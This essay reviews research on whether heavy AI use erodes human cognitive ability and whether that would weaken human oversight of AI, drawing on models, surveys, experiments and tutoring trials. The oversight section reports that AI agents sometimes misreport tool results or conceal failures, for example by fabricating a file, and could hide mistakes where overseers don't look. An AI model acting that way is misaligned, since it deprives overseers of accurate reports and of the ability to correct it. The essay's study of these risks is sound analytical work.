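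Dickens suggested a new model to explain both results. In this model, children change their surroundings often as their ability grows. Young adults do so less and less, because a new job or group of friends is less likely to suit them better than the one they have. The last few changes therefore affect them for life. Dickens called late adolescence or early adulthood a possible "Social Critical Period". This result was preliminary, but if it is right, reliance on AI could matter most when people are choosing a course, a first job and a circle of friends.

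### A model in which lost skill hardly returns

Three mathematical models from 2026 describe what might happen over longer periods. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, follow two quantities that range from 0 to 1. H is human capability, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. In slightly simplified form:

rate of change of H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

rate of change of D = D(1 − D) × [γ(K − H) + δD]

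In the first equation, α is the speed of learning and β is the speed of forgetting. The factor (1 − D) means people learn only from tasks they still do themselves. The factor (H + ε) means they learn faster the more they already know. Without ε, someone whose capability had reached zero could never learn anything again. Park and colleagues set ε, which accounts for education and training, at 0.01, making relearning possible but very slow at first.

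In the second equation, K is the AI's capability. People delegate more when the AI is more capable than they are. γ sets how quickly this happens, and δ adds social pressure from others who delegate. When K is below 1, people can end up in one of two stable states, either full capability with no delegation or no capability with full delegation.

Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 steps. Average capability ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85, 0.16 when K was 0.90, and 0.05 when K was 0.95. They conclude that capability collapses once K passes a threshold of about 0.85.

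The threshold comes from the equations and the starting values, and Park and colleagues call it a hypothesis. The simulated people start with a capability of about 0.8, so 0.85 is close to the point where the AI is better than they are from the start. People who started with more skill would probably withstand a more capable AI.

The threshold also depends on the rule that people delegate when AI is better. Professional Go players are a counterexample. Programs have been better than all of them for years, which corresponds to a K of at least 1. Full capability is no longer stable at that level in the equations, yet the players improved.

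Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing an AI system's scores on tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law by human experts' scores. By this measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023. If the threshold were real, a collapse should have begun by now. But the simulation steps don't represent a fixed amount of time, so we can't use the model to predict when we should see a collapse.

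The claim of irreversibility is weaker still. Park and colleagues say that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover, but their own equation gives a much shorter time. If one step is a year and α and β are both 0.05, ten years of complete delegation would lower capability from 0.80 to 0.49, and practice without AI would restore it in about 28 years. Even a recovery from zero to 0.5 would take about 92 steps, not the roughly 2,000 they report, because learning speeds up as capability returns. With ε at 0.25 instead of 0.01, the same recovery would take 29 steps.

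Real people also learn from teachers and books that don't disappear when the average person's skill declines. Every child starts out knowing no arithmetic, and most learn it within a few years.

The data behind the model can't test these conclusions. Park and colleagues calculated each forgetting rate from a single result. For example, they treated the 17% gap in the Turkish mathematics experiment as forgetting over four sessions:

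β = −ln(1 − 0.17) ÷ 4 = 0.047 per session

A model with one adjustable rate can fit any single number exactly. The Turkish students who did worse probably learned less rather than forgot what they knew. For pilots, Park and colleagues treated a 38% failure rate on a task as a 38% decline in capability.

They also fitted the model to 102 average mathematics scores from PISA, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. It matched the scores closely with only three adjustable numbers. But they measured delegation by the share of people online, so the fit is not evidence about AI. Anything else that changed as the internet spread might fit the scores equally well. The OECD average fell gradually from 500 to 472, with no collapse that could reveal a threshold.

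Park and colleagues offer a plausible reason why calculators did little harm. They assume that a calculator takes over 1% of mental tasks and that AI takes over 80%. These percentages are guesses, but a tool that replaces practice at one skill leaves people many other chances to reason.

### Small differences at the start

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, use a similar pair of equations for one learner. Here θ is the learner's skill, p is the share of tasks the learner delegates, and A is the skill of the AI, all between 0 and 1:

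rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − A)²]

Practice raises skill and delegation lowers it, and Δ sets the strength of both effects. The squared terms measure how poor the learner's work and the AI's work are, so the learner delegates more whenever the AI's work is better. The parameter κ sets how quickly the learner's tendency to delegate changes.

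If p stays fixed, for example because a school decides how much AI its pupils may use, there is no tipping point. Skill always settles at the same level, whatever it was at the start:

final skill = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p + Δp)

With a Δ of 2, a learner who always delegates 30% of tasks ends up with a skill of 0.54.

If learners adjust p themselves, their starting point can decide the outcome. When a learner and an AI both have a skill of 0.5 and Δ is again 2, the outcome depends on whether the learner starts by delegating more or less than a third of tasks. A learner who starts at 32% becomes slightly better than the AI, relies on it less, and eventually reaches full skill. One who starts at 35% becomes slightly worse than the AI, relies on it more, and ends up with no skill.

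In the model, less skilled learners start to decline at lower levels of delegation, which implies that beginners are more vulnerable. Better AI also lowers the level at which decline begins. When the AI and the learner both have a skill of 0.9, delegating just over 5% of tasks is enough to start a decline.

These extreme outcomes depend on the rule for changing p. Learners in the model keep adjusting p as long as either they or the AI does better, so they can't settle on using AI for, say, a third of their work. Many people do, because they enjoy some tasks, don't trust AI with others, or have to pass exams without it. Huang and Vishnoi found two competing outcomes in several variations of the model, including one with multiple skills and one with mistaken beliefs about the AI's ability. But reliance still followed perceived performance in all of them.

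They also show that a learner with AI may do better at first but must eventually do worse than one without it. This follows partly from their assumption that anyone who practises without AI for long enough reaches perfect skill. If unaided learners stopped improving at 0.7 and an AI tutor could take them to 0.8, the learner with AI could end up ahead. In one variation, learners pick up something from the AI's output even when they delegate everything. If this learning is as strong as forgetting and the AI's skill is 0.9, the bad outcome is a skill of 0.45 instead of zero.

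Huang and Vishnoi describe their model as qualitative and have not fitted it to real learners. Still, it gives researchers a reason to measure whether people delegate more after seeing AI outperform them, and whether they keep doing so as their own skill falls.

### Fluid and crystallized ability

Jolakoski and colleagues model ability more broadly. In their equations, X is a person's fluid ability and Y is crystallized ability, both on an IQ scale:

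rate of change of X = m₁ + b₁X + c₁Y

rate of change of Y = m₂ + b₂Y + c₂X

The constants m₁ and m₂ are steady inputs, and b₁ and b₂ are negative, so each ability would decline without support. Reasoning also helps people acquire knowledge (c₂), and knowledge helps them reason (c₁). Without AI, X settles at about 88 and Y at about 105. Jolakoski and colleagues chose the numbers so that the model would resemble normal ageing between 20 and 60.

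AI enters as a third variable, Z, which changes much faster than human ability. It alters the four coefficients. For c₂, for example:

new c₂ = c₂ + ω × R⁴ ÷ (R⁴ + 1)

R is AI's capability divided by the person's. The fraction is close to 0 when AI is much weaker than the person and approaches 1 as AI becomes much stronger. The number ω sets how large AI's effect can become and whether it helps or harms.

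Jolakoski and colleagues tried many values of ω because there are no data to estimate it from. In one set of calculations, AI makes fluid ability fade faster but also makes reasoning contribute more to knowledge. In the table, the harmful effect stays at half the size of the original coefficient while the helpful one varies.

| Helpful effect, relative to the original coefficient | Change in fluid ability | Change in crystallized ability |
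|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −5.8 | −4.1 |
| 0.70 | −2.1 | +3.4 |
| 1.20 | +2.3 | +12.2 |

The same equations can therefore produce a decline in both abilities, a mixed result or an improvement in both. The researchers build in an assumption about whether AI harms people, so they can't learn from the model whether it does.

Most of these changes are gradual, but a tipping point appears if AI weakens reasoning's contribution to knowledge enough. For this effect alone to produce a tipping point, its maximum strength must be at least 1.234 times the original contribution, so at full strength reasoning would reduce a person's knowledge instead of adding to it. Past the tipping point, the equations have no stable state with positive crystallized ability. If AI then disappeared, the original coefficients would return, and X and Y would move back to 88 and 105 over decades.

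The model describes one person. To apply it to a population, researchers would have to add differences between people and the ways schools and workplaces connect them.

A fourth simulation shows even more clearly how the form of a model can determine its result. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) looked for conditions in which a person and an AI would do better together than either would alone. They found none, even when they removed all loss of skill. When they added a term that let the person's ability improve the joint result, the pair did better than either alone.

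### How many people let AI think for them?

AI use is already common enough among students that any losses in individual users could lower the group's average ability. eSchool News' *AI for homework* (2026) reports RAND survey data showing that the share of American middle school, high school and college students who used AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025. Most of the increase was among younger students, while use at college stayed fairly steady. Across the OECD, 46% of 15-year-olds use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn.

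These figures don't measure how much thinking AI replaces. A student who asks AI why an answer is wrong counts as a user, and so does one who copies the answer. The share who mainly took answers was 61% in the second fractions experiment, while only 9% of the American undergraduates who used AI had it write their essay.

Applying both shares to the 62% of students who use AI for homework gives a rough idea of how much individuals would have to lose to lower the overall average by 1.5 IQ points. If 61% of these students mainly took answers, that group would be 38% of all students, and each member would have to lose about four points. If the share were 9%, the group would be less than 6% of all students, and each member would have to lose about 27 points, which is implausible. A four-point loss is about as large as the effect of two years of basic schooling. It is conceivable after a childhood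 of heavy reliance on AI, but far beyond anything researchers have measured.

In the 2025 PISA science test, students who never or almost never used AI to draft writing assignments scored 509, while those who used it this way every day or almost every day scored 481, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). The 28-point gap remained after adjusting for socio-economic status, and the OECD found similar patterns for other uses, such as preliminary research on a new topic.

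AI may have caused some of this gap, but weaker students may also ask AI for more drafts, and adjusting for family background doesn't rule that out. If AI had caused the whole gap and a quarter of students used it daily, the average score should have fallen by about seven points. The OECD average in science did not change between 2022 and 2025, when chatbots came into wide use. Something else could have raised scores and hidden a loss, but these results show no sign of a large fall in science scores caused by AI.

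### Children and trained adults

Adults can probably recover much of a skill they stop practising, but a ten-year-old who never learns to plan an argument has no skill to recover, and may also learn less from later lessons that depend on it. The growth in AI use for homework among younger students therefore matters more than the same growth in AI use among adults would.

But children are easier to protect from such losses than adults in one respect, because they spend much of the day in classrooms where a teacher can see them work. They also have more years left to learn.

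If only young people were affected, the average IQ of adults would fall slowly. Suppose that everyone who starts work from now on has an IQ 2.7 points lower than they would have had without AI, and that a working life lasts 45 years. After ten years, these people would make up 22% of the workforce, and the workforce's average IQ would be 0.6 points lower. After 20 years, it would be 1.2 points lower.

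The social feedback would be weak in most workplaces during that time, because the older colleagues who set the example would have learned their skills without AI. Children in a school class are all the same age and have grown up with the same tools, so they could begin to expect less of one another long before a decline was visible among adults.

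## Would a decline in general ability make human oversight of AI worse?

A fall of about three IQ points would probably make human oversight of AI slightly worse. Haste, weak incentives and lack of practice are likely to harm it more, and AI systems are improving much faster than people could plausibly decline.

### The argument that oversight wears people down

Someone who supervises an AI agent has to follow its plan, notice when a step goes wrong and foresee what each action might cause, often while doing their own work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this takes sustained attention, knowledge of the field and slow, deliberate reasoning. Agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than people can read them, so users take shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, assume an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes automated tests.

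According to Mitchell and colleagues, long use of AI erodes the abilities that supervision requires, and this can make the AI worse too. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings, and often judge agents by how rarely users disapprove of them. A tired user may approve a plan just because it reads well. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, which will make the next user less careful.

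The claim about what supervision demands has good support, because research on automation since Bainbridge has found that people are bad at watching reliable systems. The evidence that general ability erodes is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment and rely partly on the Polish colonoscopy study, the EEG study of essay writers and Gerlich's survey, none of which shows a lasting loss of general ability. They also cite a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post whose writers found supervising AI dull. Boredom is a problem for oversight, but people can be bored without having lost any ability.

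Mitchell and colleagues call the effect on training a "potential" feedback loop, and only part of it has direct support. They cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them, so approval can reward bad behaviour. They cite no case in which a decline in overseers' ability made a model worse. Tiredness would be enough to cause the loop, even without any loss of ability. Developers are also replacing some human ratings with ratings from AI. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that human feedback will keep correcting models, but it would also weaken the loop, which depends on human ratings.

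### How well ability predicts performance at work

Psychologists have studied for decades how well ability tests predict job performance, though not in jobs overseeing AI. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation at 0.51, which made general ability one of the best predictors. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered the estimate to 0.31.

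They disagreed with Schmidt and Hunter about a statistical correction. Researchers can measure performance only among people who got the job. If an employer hired by test score, those people differ less in ability than the applicants did, which weakens the correlation between test scores and performance. Researchers therefore adjust it upwards. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*). Employers had almost never used the test under study to hire these people, so a large adjustment was unjustified. A newer analysis by Griebe and colleagues pooled 113 studies from this century and found a correlation of only 0.23.

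Researchers still dispute the lower figures. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends the larger corrections and rejects the claim that ability predicts performance much less well than psychologists had thought. Sackett and colleagues reply that the corrections would matter only if employers had hired a tenth of applicants or fewer, using methods that correlated very strongly with the test.

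Three IQ points are 0.2 standard deviations. If the correlation between ability and job performance is 0.31, an average worker who lost three points would perform about 0.06 standard deviations worse and fall from the 50th percentile to between the 47th and the 48th. With Schmidt and Hunter's correlation of 0.51, the same worker would fall to the 46th. This calculation assumes that losing three points has the same effect as never having had them.

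Overseeing AI may depend on ability more than the average job does. Griebe and colleagues suggest that the correlation between ability and job performance has fallen partly because employers now count teamwork as part of performance, and teamwork depends less on reasoning. Sackett and colleagues also expect ability to be more closely related to a person's best performance than to their usual performance. An engineer who takes over from a failing agent needs to perform at their best, while someone approving one routine request after another is performing at their usual level, which depends more on effort.

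Knowledge probably matters more than general ability in either case. Tests of job knowledge correlate at 0.40 with performance. General ability helps people acquire that knowledge, and Sackett and colleagues still consider it the best available predictor for jobs that require long, expensive training.

### Who accepts a wrong answer from AI?

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested more directly whether reasoning ability protects people from an AI's mistakes. The 1,372 participants were given seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many people answer ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

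Most participants could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers secretly had it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a confident explanation. Participants consulted it on just over half of the questions. The table shows how often they answered correctly in the first and third experiments, including on questions where they didn't consult the chatbot.

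| Experiment | Without AI | With AI that was right | With AI that was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (359 people) | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no reward or feedback (212 people) | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with reward and feedback (238 people) | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

When people in the first experiment consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer as their own 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". But the figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because people working alone got more than half the questions wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people were already tempted to give. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), although it was wrong about half the time.

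Shaw and Nave measured fluid ability with a two-minute test. Across all three experiments, when the chatbot was wrong, people accepted its answer 73% of the time, corrected it 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the question wrong 7% of the time. The odds of accepting the wrong answer rather than correcting it were 63% lower for each additional standard deviation of fluid ability.

By that estimate, a fall of three IQ points would raise the odds of accepting a wrong answer by about 22%. Among people who either accepted or corrected a wrong answer, the share who accepted it would rise from 79% to 82%. A two-minute test measures ability imprecisely, so the true effect could be somewhat larger. Abler people may also do better because they are more likely to know the right answer, rather than because they check AI more carefully.

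In the second experiment, fluid ability did not predict whether people followed the chatbot. But the analysis combined the chatbot's right and wrong answers. If people with higher fluid ability followed more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, the two effects would cancel out.

Working conditions had larger effects than a three-point decline would. In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per question cut the share of questions people answered correctly without AI from 47% to 33%. In the third, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without reward or feedback. Overseers rarely find out so quickly whether a decision was right, and because the third experiment combined rewards with feedback, it can't show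 how much rewards alone would help.

People who trusted AI more were also much more likely to accept its mistakes. Those who enjoy thinking hard were less likely to accept them, and the difference was almost as large as for fluid ability. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an earlier experiment on food choices, found that people who enjoy thinking hard relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think before accepting it. An employer could therefore hire very able people and still get poor oversight from those who trust the system too much or have no time to check it.

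### How many capable people would be left?

A small fall in average IQ greatly reduces the number of people with very high scores. The table shows the effect of a fall from 100 to 97 if the standard deviation remains 15.

| IQ threshold | Share above it before | Share above it after | Reduction in the number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 15.87% | 11.51% | 27% |
| 130 | 2.28% | 1.39% | 39% |
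| 145 | 0.13% | 0.07% | 49% |

In a country with ten million workers, the number with an IQ above 130 would fall from 228,000 to 139,000. But employers usually have a fixed number of posts to fill and don't require a particular IQ, so they would still have as many overseers as before. If they filled those posts with the most able 1% of the population, the lowest IQ among the people they hired would drop from about 135 to 132, and the average would also drop by three points.

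Better hiring could make up for a loss of that size. Sackett and colleagues calculate that five common hiring methods, including structured interviews and tests of integrity, together correlate 0.56 with job performance. Adding an ability test raises the correlation to 0.61. If an employer hires the best tenth of applicants, the average performance of the people hired is:

advantage over the average applicant = 1.755 × correlation

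The better method therefore raises the advantage from 0.98 to 1.07 standard deviations. This gain of 0.09 is larger than the loss of 0.06 that a three-point fall in ability would cause. Some employers may still leave out the ability test because black applicants score lower on average, so using it can make the workforce less diverse.

Hiring could also get worse. If applicants used chatbots to write their applications and answer take-home tests, and the correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.50, the employer would lose 0.11 standard deviations, more than it would lose from the decline in ability. When one hospital gets better at finding capable radiologists, others may be left with fewer. Training avoids this problem because it increases the number of capable people.

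A decline confined to the weakest half of the population would leave the number of people above 130 unchanged. That number also depends on how spread out the scores are. With an average of 97, a standard deviation of 16.5 would keep the share above 130 at 2.28%, while a standard deviation of 14 would cut it to 0.92%. Scores moved apart among the American teenagers and closer together among the Danish conscripts, which suggests that either change is possible.

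A population average also can't show whether the people who oversee AI would lose more or less ability than most people. Programmers who supervise coding agents use AI much more than most people do, so if heavy use lowers ability, they might lose more than average. But they might lose less, because they know more about what the tools get wrong.

### AI is improving faster than people could decline

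The best reason to doubt that a three-point decline matters is that the gap between people and AI is growing because AI is improving. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI chose experiments in eight open-ended AI research tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts. AI's efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Even at 0.33 IQ points a year, the fastest estimate of Norway's decline, people would lose less than a tenth of a point in three months.

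If AI produces work that nobody can follow, it makes little difference whether the overseer has an IQ of 130 or 127. Preventing a decline in human ability would then do little to preserve oversight, and it might be better to work on oversight methods that don't require people to understand every step.

But a more capable AI system isn't necessarily safer to leave alone. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Yin and colleagues, who found that training models to reason better also made them more likely to make up tools or misreport what a tool had done. Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence that agents sometimes conceal failures, for example by fabricating a file. An agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could hide its mistakes there. Oversight therefore becomes harder as the gap grows, but it is still necessary.

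### A proof that nobody has to follow line by line

Mathematicians already have a way to check work that is too long for a person to follow. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, found with the company's AI, Claude, was 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

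Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. The checker rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The community that maintains Lean certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks. A decline in mathematicians' ability to follow long arguments wouldn't have made this checking less reliable.

People still have to judge whether the computer has checked the right statement. The Riemann hypothesis is about where the zeta function equals zero. If someone defined the function only in a region where it never equals zero, the hypothesis would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how people wrote the definitions and a formal statement of the hypothesis for Lean's shared library. Checking a statement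 and its definitions takes expertise, but far less work than checking 17 million lines. People also have to trust the checking program and make sure the proof doesn't rely on unproved assumptions.

This lets people use work from an author they have no reason to trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, as saying that mathematicians most like being able to work with people they have never met. They can also use work from an AI whose reasoning they can't follow.

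Few other kinds of oversight can work this way, because they lack an exact statement of what counts as correct. Programmers can prove that software meets a precise specification, but someone has to decide whether the specification describes what users need. There is no formal definition of a good treatment plan for a patient or a wise email to a customer, so a computer can't prove that an AI agent has produced one.

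### Judging research that nobody can check yet

AI safety research is another area where people still have to rely on judgment. For the TASTE test, Baig and colleagues asked AI models which of two research proposals an experienced safety researcher had preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models did no better than chance, which is 50%. In November 2026 Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models and found that two scored near chance and one below it.

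The models' weakness may be partly fixable. The models gave too much weight to how directly each proposal answered the question it responded to. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 was right 69% of the time when the two proposals responded to different questions. Each model's score could also be off by about ten percentage points, because there were only 92 pairs.

A more basic limitation is that nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded. The test measures agreement with researchers, so a model with better judgment than theirs would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. A commenter on the work of Baig and colleagues also estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and argued that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion.

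*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a related weakness when AI proposed research instead of judging it. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that researchers in the same fields published in 2026. In a blind review by experts, the AI proposals fell furthest behind on expected success.

TasteVal seems to be evidence against this, but in TasteVal the AI could run experiments and learn from the results. People's judgment is more valuable when results take years or depend on systems that don't exist yet. Since even experienced safety researchers often disagree about proposals, more time to discuss them and more experienced researchers would probably improve oversight more than three extra IQ points would.

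### How much ability does an overseer with an AI assistant need?

Overseers can use AI to check AI, so they might not need much ability of their own. The usual reply is that they still need enough unaided ability to recognise when their assistant is wrong.

The first experiment by Shaw and Nave suggests that people can benefit from an assistant even if they rarely notice its mistakes. Participants answered 71.0% of questions correctly when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. If p is the share of questions on which it is right, they do as well with it as without it when:

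71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) = 45.8

This gives a p of about 0.36, so access to the chatbot would improve people's average accuracy as long as the chatbot was right more than 36% of the time. But a good average is not enough when a single mistake can be very harmful, because an overseer's job is to catch the cases in which the AI is wrong.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 serious errors in a year, and a second AI catches 95% of them. A person reviews the remaining 50 and misses 79%, the share of people who accepted a wrong answer in the earlier calculation, so about 40 errors get through. If the reviewer's IQ fell by three points, the share missed would rise to 82%, and 41 errors would get through. If the second AI improved and caught 97%, only about 25 would get through, even with the reviewer's lower IQ.

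These numbers are invented, and they are based on the assumption that the person is as likely to catch an error the second AI misses as any other error. But those errors may be the hardest to see. Two AI systems with similar training may also overlook the same problems. If the second AI missed a whole class of errors, improving it in other ways wouldn't help catch them, and the person would be the only independent check.

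The reply is therefore right that overseers need some ability of their own, but that doesn't mean they need to match the AI, or that they would lack general ability rather than a specific skill. A radiologist who can read a scan can reject an AI's mistaken all-clear without knowing how the AI works. A fall of three IQ points would hardly affect that skill, but a trainee who has always relied on the AI may never acquire it.

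## How could the loss be prevented, and how would it be detected?

The best-tested way to prevent the loss is to give students AI tools that leave the thinking to the students. Researchers have also tested software that makes people think before they accept AI advice, but only in short experiments. They have much less evidence about how to maintain the skills of people who already oversee AI.

### AI tutors that make students work

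*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI tutor with small-group problem solving in a Harvard physics class in autumn 2023. The tutor ran on GPT-4 and was given a worked solution to every problem. It was instructed to reveal one step at a time and to encourage students to try a problem before seeing the answer, but it would give the answer to a student who insisted.

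The 194 students learned one topic from the tutor at home and another in class. They spent a median of 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with about an hour in class. Their median test score rose from 2.75 before the lessons to 4.5 after the tutor and 3.5 after the class. But these scores are weak evidence about unaided performance, because Kestin and colleagues don't report that anyone supervised the test or stopped students from using AI during it.

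*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial in Nigeria that tested students without AI, on paper and with monitors in the room. The trial offered 15-year-olds at nine schools twelve after-school English sessions over six weeks. Pairs of students shared a computer and worked with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, while teachers kept them on task. The opening prompts asked the chatbot to act as a tutor instead of simply giving answers. Students who won a place by lottery scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who didn't, and 0.21 higher on the school's regular exam, which covered the whole year's material.

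The students not offered a place got no extra sessions, so some of the gain may come from having up to 18 more hours of English. Also, 36% of the students offered a place and 50% of the others missed the final test. De Simone and colleagues still found a benefit when they made pessimistic assumptions about the missing students.

The largest trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), covered 7,200 students in 55 classes. The researchers helped instructors build AI tools for their own courses, mostly in applied mathematics, statistics and business analysis. Some built coaches that answered questions with further questions, and others built simulated clients for students to interview. Most required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer. The researchers randomly chose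 which classes introduced the tools immediately and which waited a term.

Students in classes with the tools gained 0.32 standard deviations relative to those in the waiting classes (margin of error 0.06 to 0.59) on exams without AI, most of which were supervised and on paper. Students in the waiting classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots, so the trial compares purpose-built AI with whatever students would otherwise have done. It also can't show which of the many tools helped.

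Experiments that steer people towards different uses of the same AI tool are better evidence that the way people use it matters. Contractor and Reyes found six of these. Steering learners away from simply taking answers raised their later test scores in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. One of the four used the tutor with safeguards that Bastani and colleagues tested in Turkey, and another required pupils to take notes. In one of the other two, students learned no more from the tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the other, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results, although written guidance did help in a different experiment.

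AI tutors may also do about as well as human ones. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial by the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi with 165 pupils at five British schools, expert tutors checked every message an AI drafted. They approved 76% with at most a tiny edit, and pupils who chatted with the supervised AI learned at least as much as those who chatted with human tutors. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring on questions from the GRE, the American graduate school admission test. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a trial of an AI tutor for British science exams, found a gain of 0.33 standard deviations over ordinary revision, but 31% of the pupils dropped out, and dropout was higher among those without the tutor.

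All these trials measured how well students learned a subject. They are good evidence that AI doesn't have to stop people from acquiring skills, but they did not test whether a well-designed tutor protects general ability.

### Software that asks for a person's own judgment first

Adults at work rarely want a tutor, but software can still make them think before they accept an AI's advice. In an experiment in *To Trust or to Think*, people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

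| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Judgment first, button or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

These designs prevented some of the mistakes that the AI caused, but people using them still did much worse than people without AI on the questions where it caused mistakes. The designs also didn't improve overall accuracy. All three did about equally well, so the experiment can't show that judging first is better than just waiting.

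People rated the software as more complex when it made them think (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked it slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. A 30-second wait is trivial for one decision, but it adds up to 50 minutes a day for someone who makes 100.

Making people think first doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three designs meant to make them think first failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who don't enjoy thinking hard.

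The kind of question reviewers are asked also affects how much they overrely on AI. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work more mentally demanding, but people thought the question about changing a step was more helpful. A developer who relied on user ratings would choose the less effective design. The result is relevant to coding agents, whose users now mostly review plans.

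Both experiments measured the mistakes people made while the AI was available, and both were too short to show whether judging first also preserves people's skill.

### Keeping up skills at work

Aviation has the most experience with this problem. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines that errors in manual flying had increased. It encouraged them to include manual flying in training and to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when the workload was low. The advice was voluntary and set no minimum number of hours.

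Flying by hand may not preserve the skills that fade fastest, such as keeping track of where the aircraft is. A pilot who steers by hand while the computer plots the route doesn't practise that. Similarly, a programmer who types out a design that an AI produced practises typing more than design.

Mitchell and colleagues have the most detailed proposals for people who oversee AI agents. They suggest that developers should:

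- have users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation;
- pause the agent before an important action and ask the user what assumption the approval depends on;
- present a complete piece of work for review, instead of many separate steps, so that users can see how the actions fit together;
- let software check anything that doesn't need human judgment.

Employers could have overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, take breaks, and rotate between tasks or between assisted and unassisted work. They could also train overseers to recognise typical AI errors and their own lapses of attention, and stop rewarding them for the amount of work they approve.

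Mitchell and colleagues did not test any of these measures. The food and writing experiments provide some direct evidence for recording one's own view and for questions about assumptions. The evidence for regular unaided work comes mainly from comparisons such as the one between short-haul and long-haul pilots. Breaks and rotation make sense given research on fatigue, but that research doesn't show that they preserve skill. Switching between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task looks more promising than switching between different tasks, because it provides practice as well as a change.

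Lost skills usually come back faster than people first learned them. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported that relearning a list of meaningless syllables after a month took him about a fifth less time than learning it originally. People probably retain more of a skill they have used for years than of a list of syllables. But none of the studies of pilots and doctors described earlier retrained people and timed their recovery, so they don't show how many hours of practice would restore a lost skill. Fast relearning is also little help in an emergency, when an overseer needs the skill immediately.

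Practice without AI also costs money. Suppose AI lets a programmer produce 20% more, and the employer requires one day in ten without it. Average output then falls from 120% to 118% of the unaided level, a loss of 1.7%. The employer pays for this every month, but benefits only when an unaided programmer prevents a failure. The programmer may also take the skill to a competitor. Employers therefore have the strongest reason to pay for practice where they bear the cost of failures, as airlines and hospitals often do. Elsewhere, insurers or regulators might have to require it. The EU's AI Act will require overseers of high-risk systems to be competent, but it doesn't say how often they should practise.

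### A study that could isolate AI's effect

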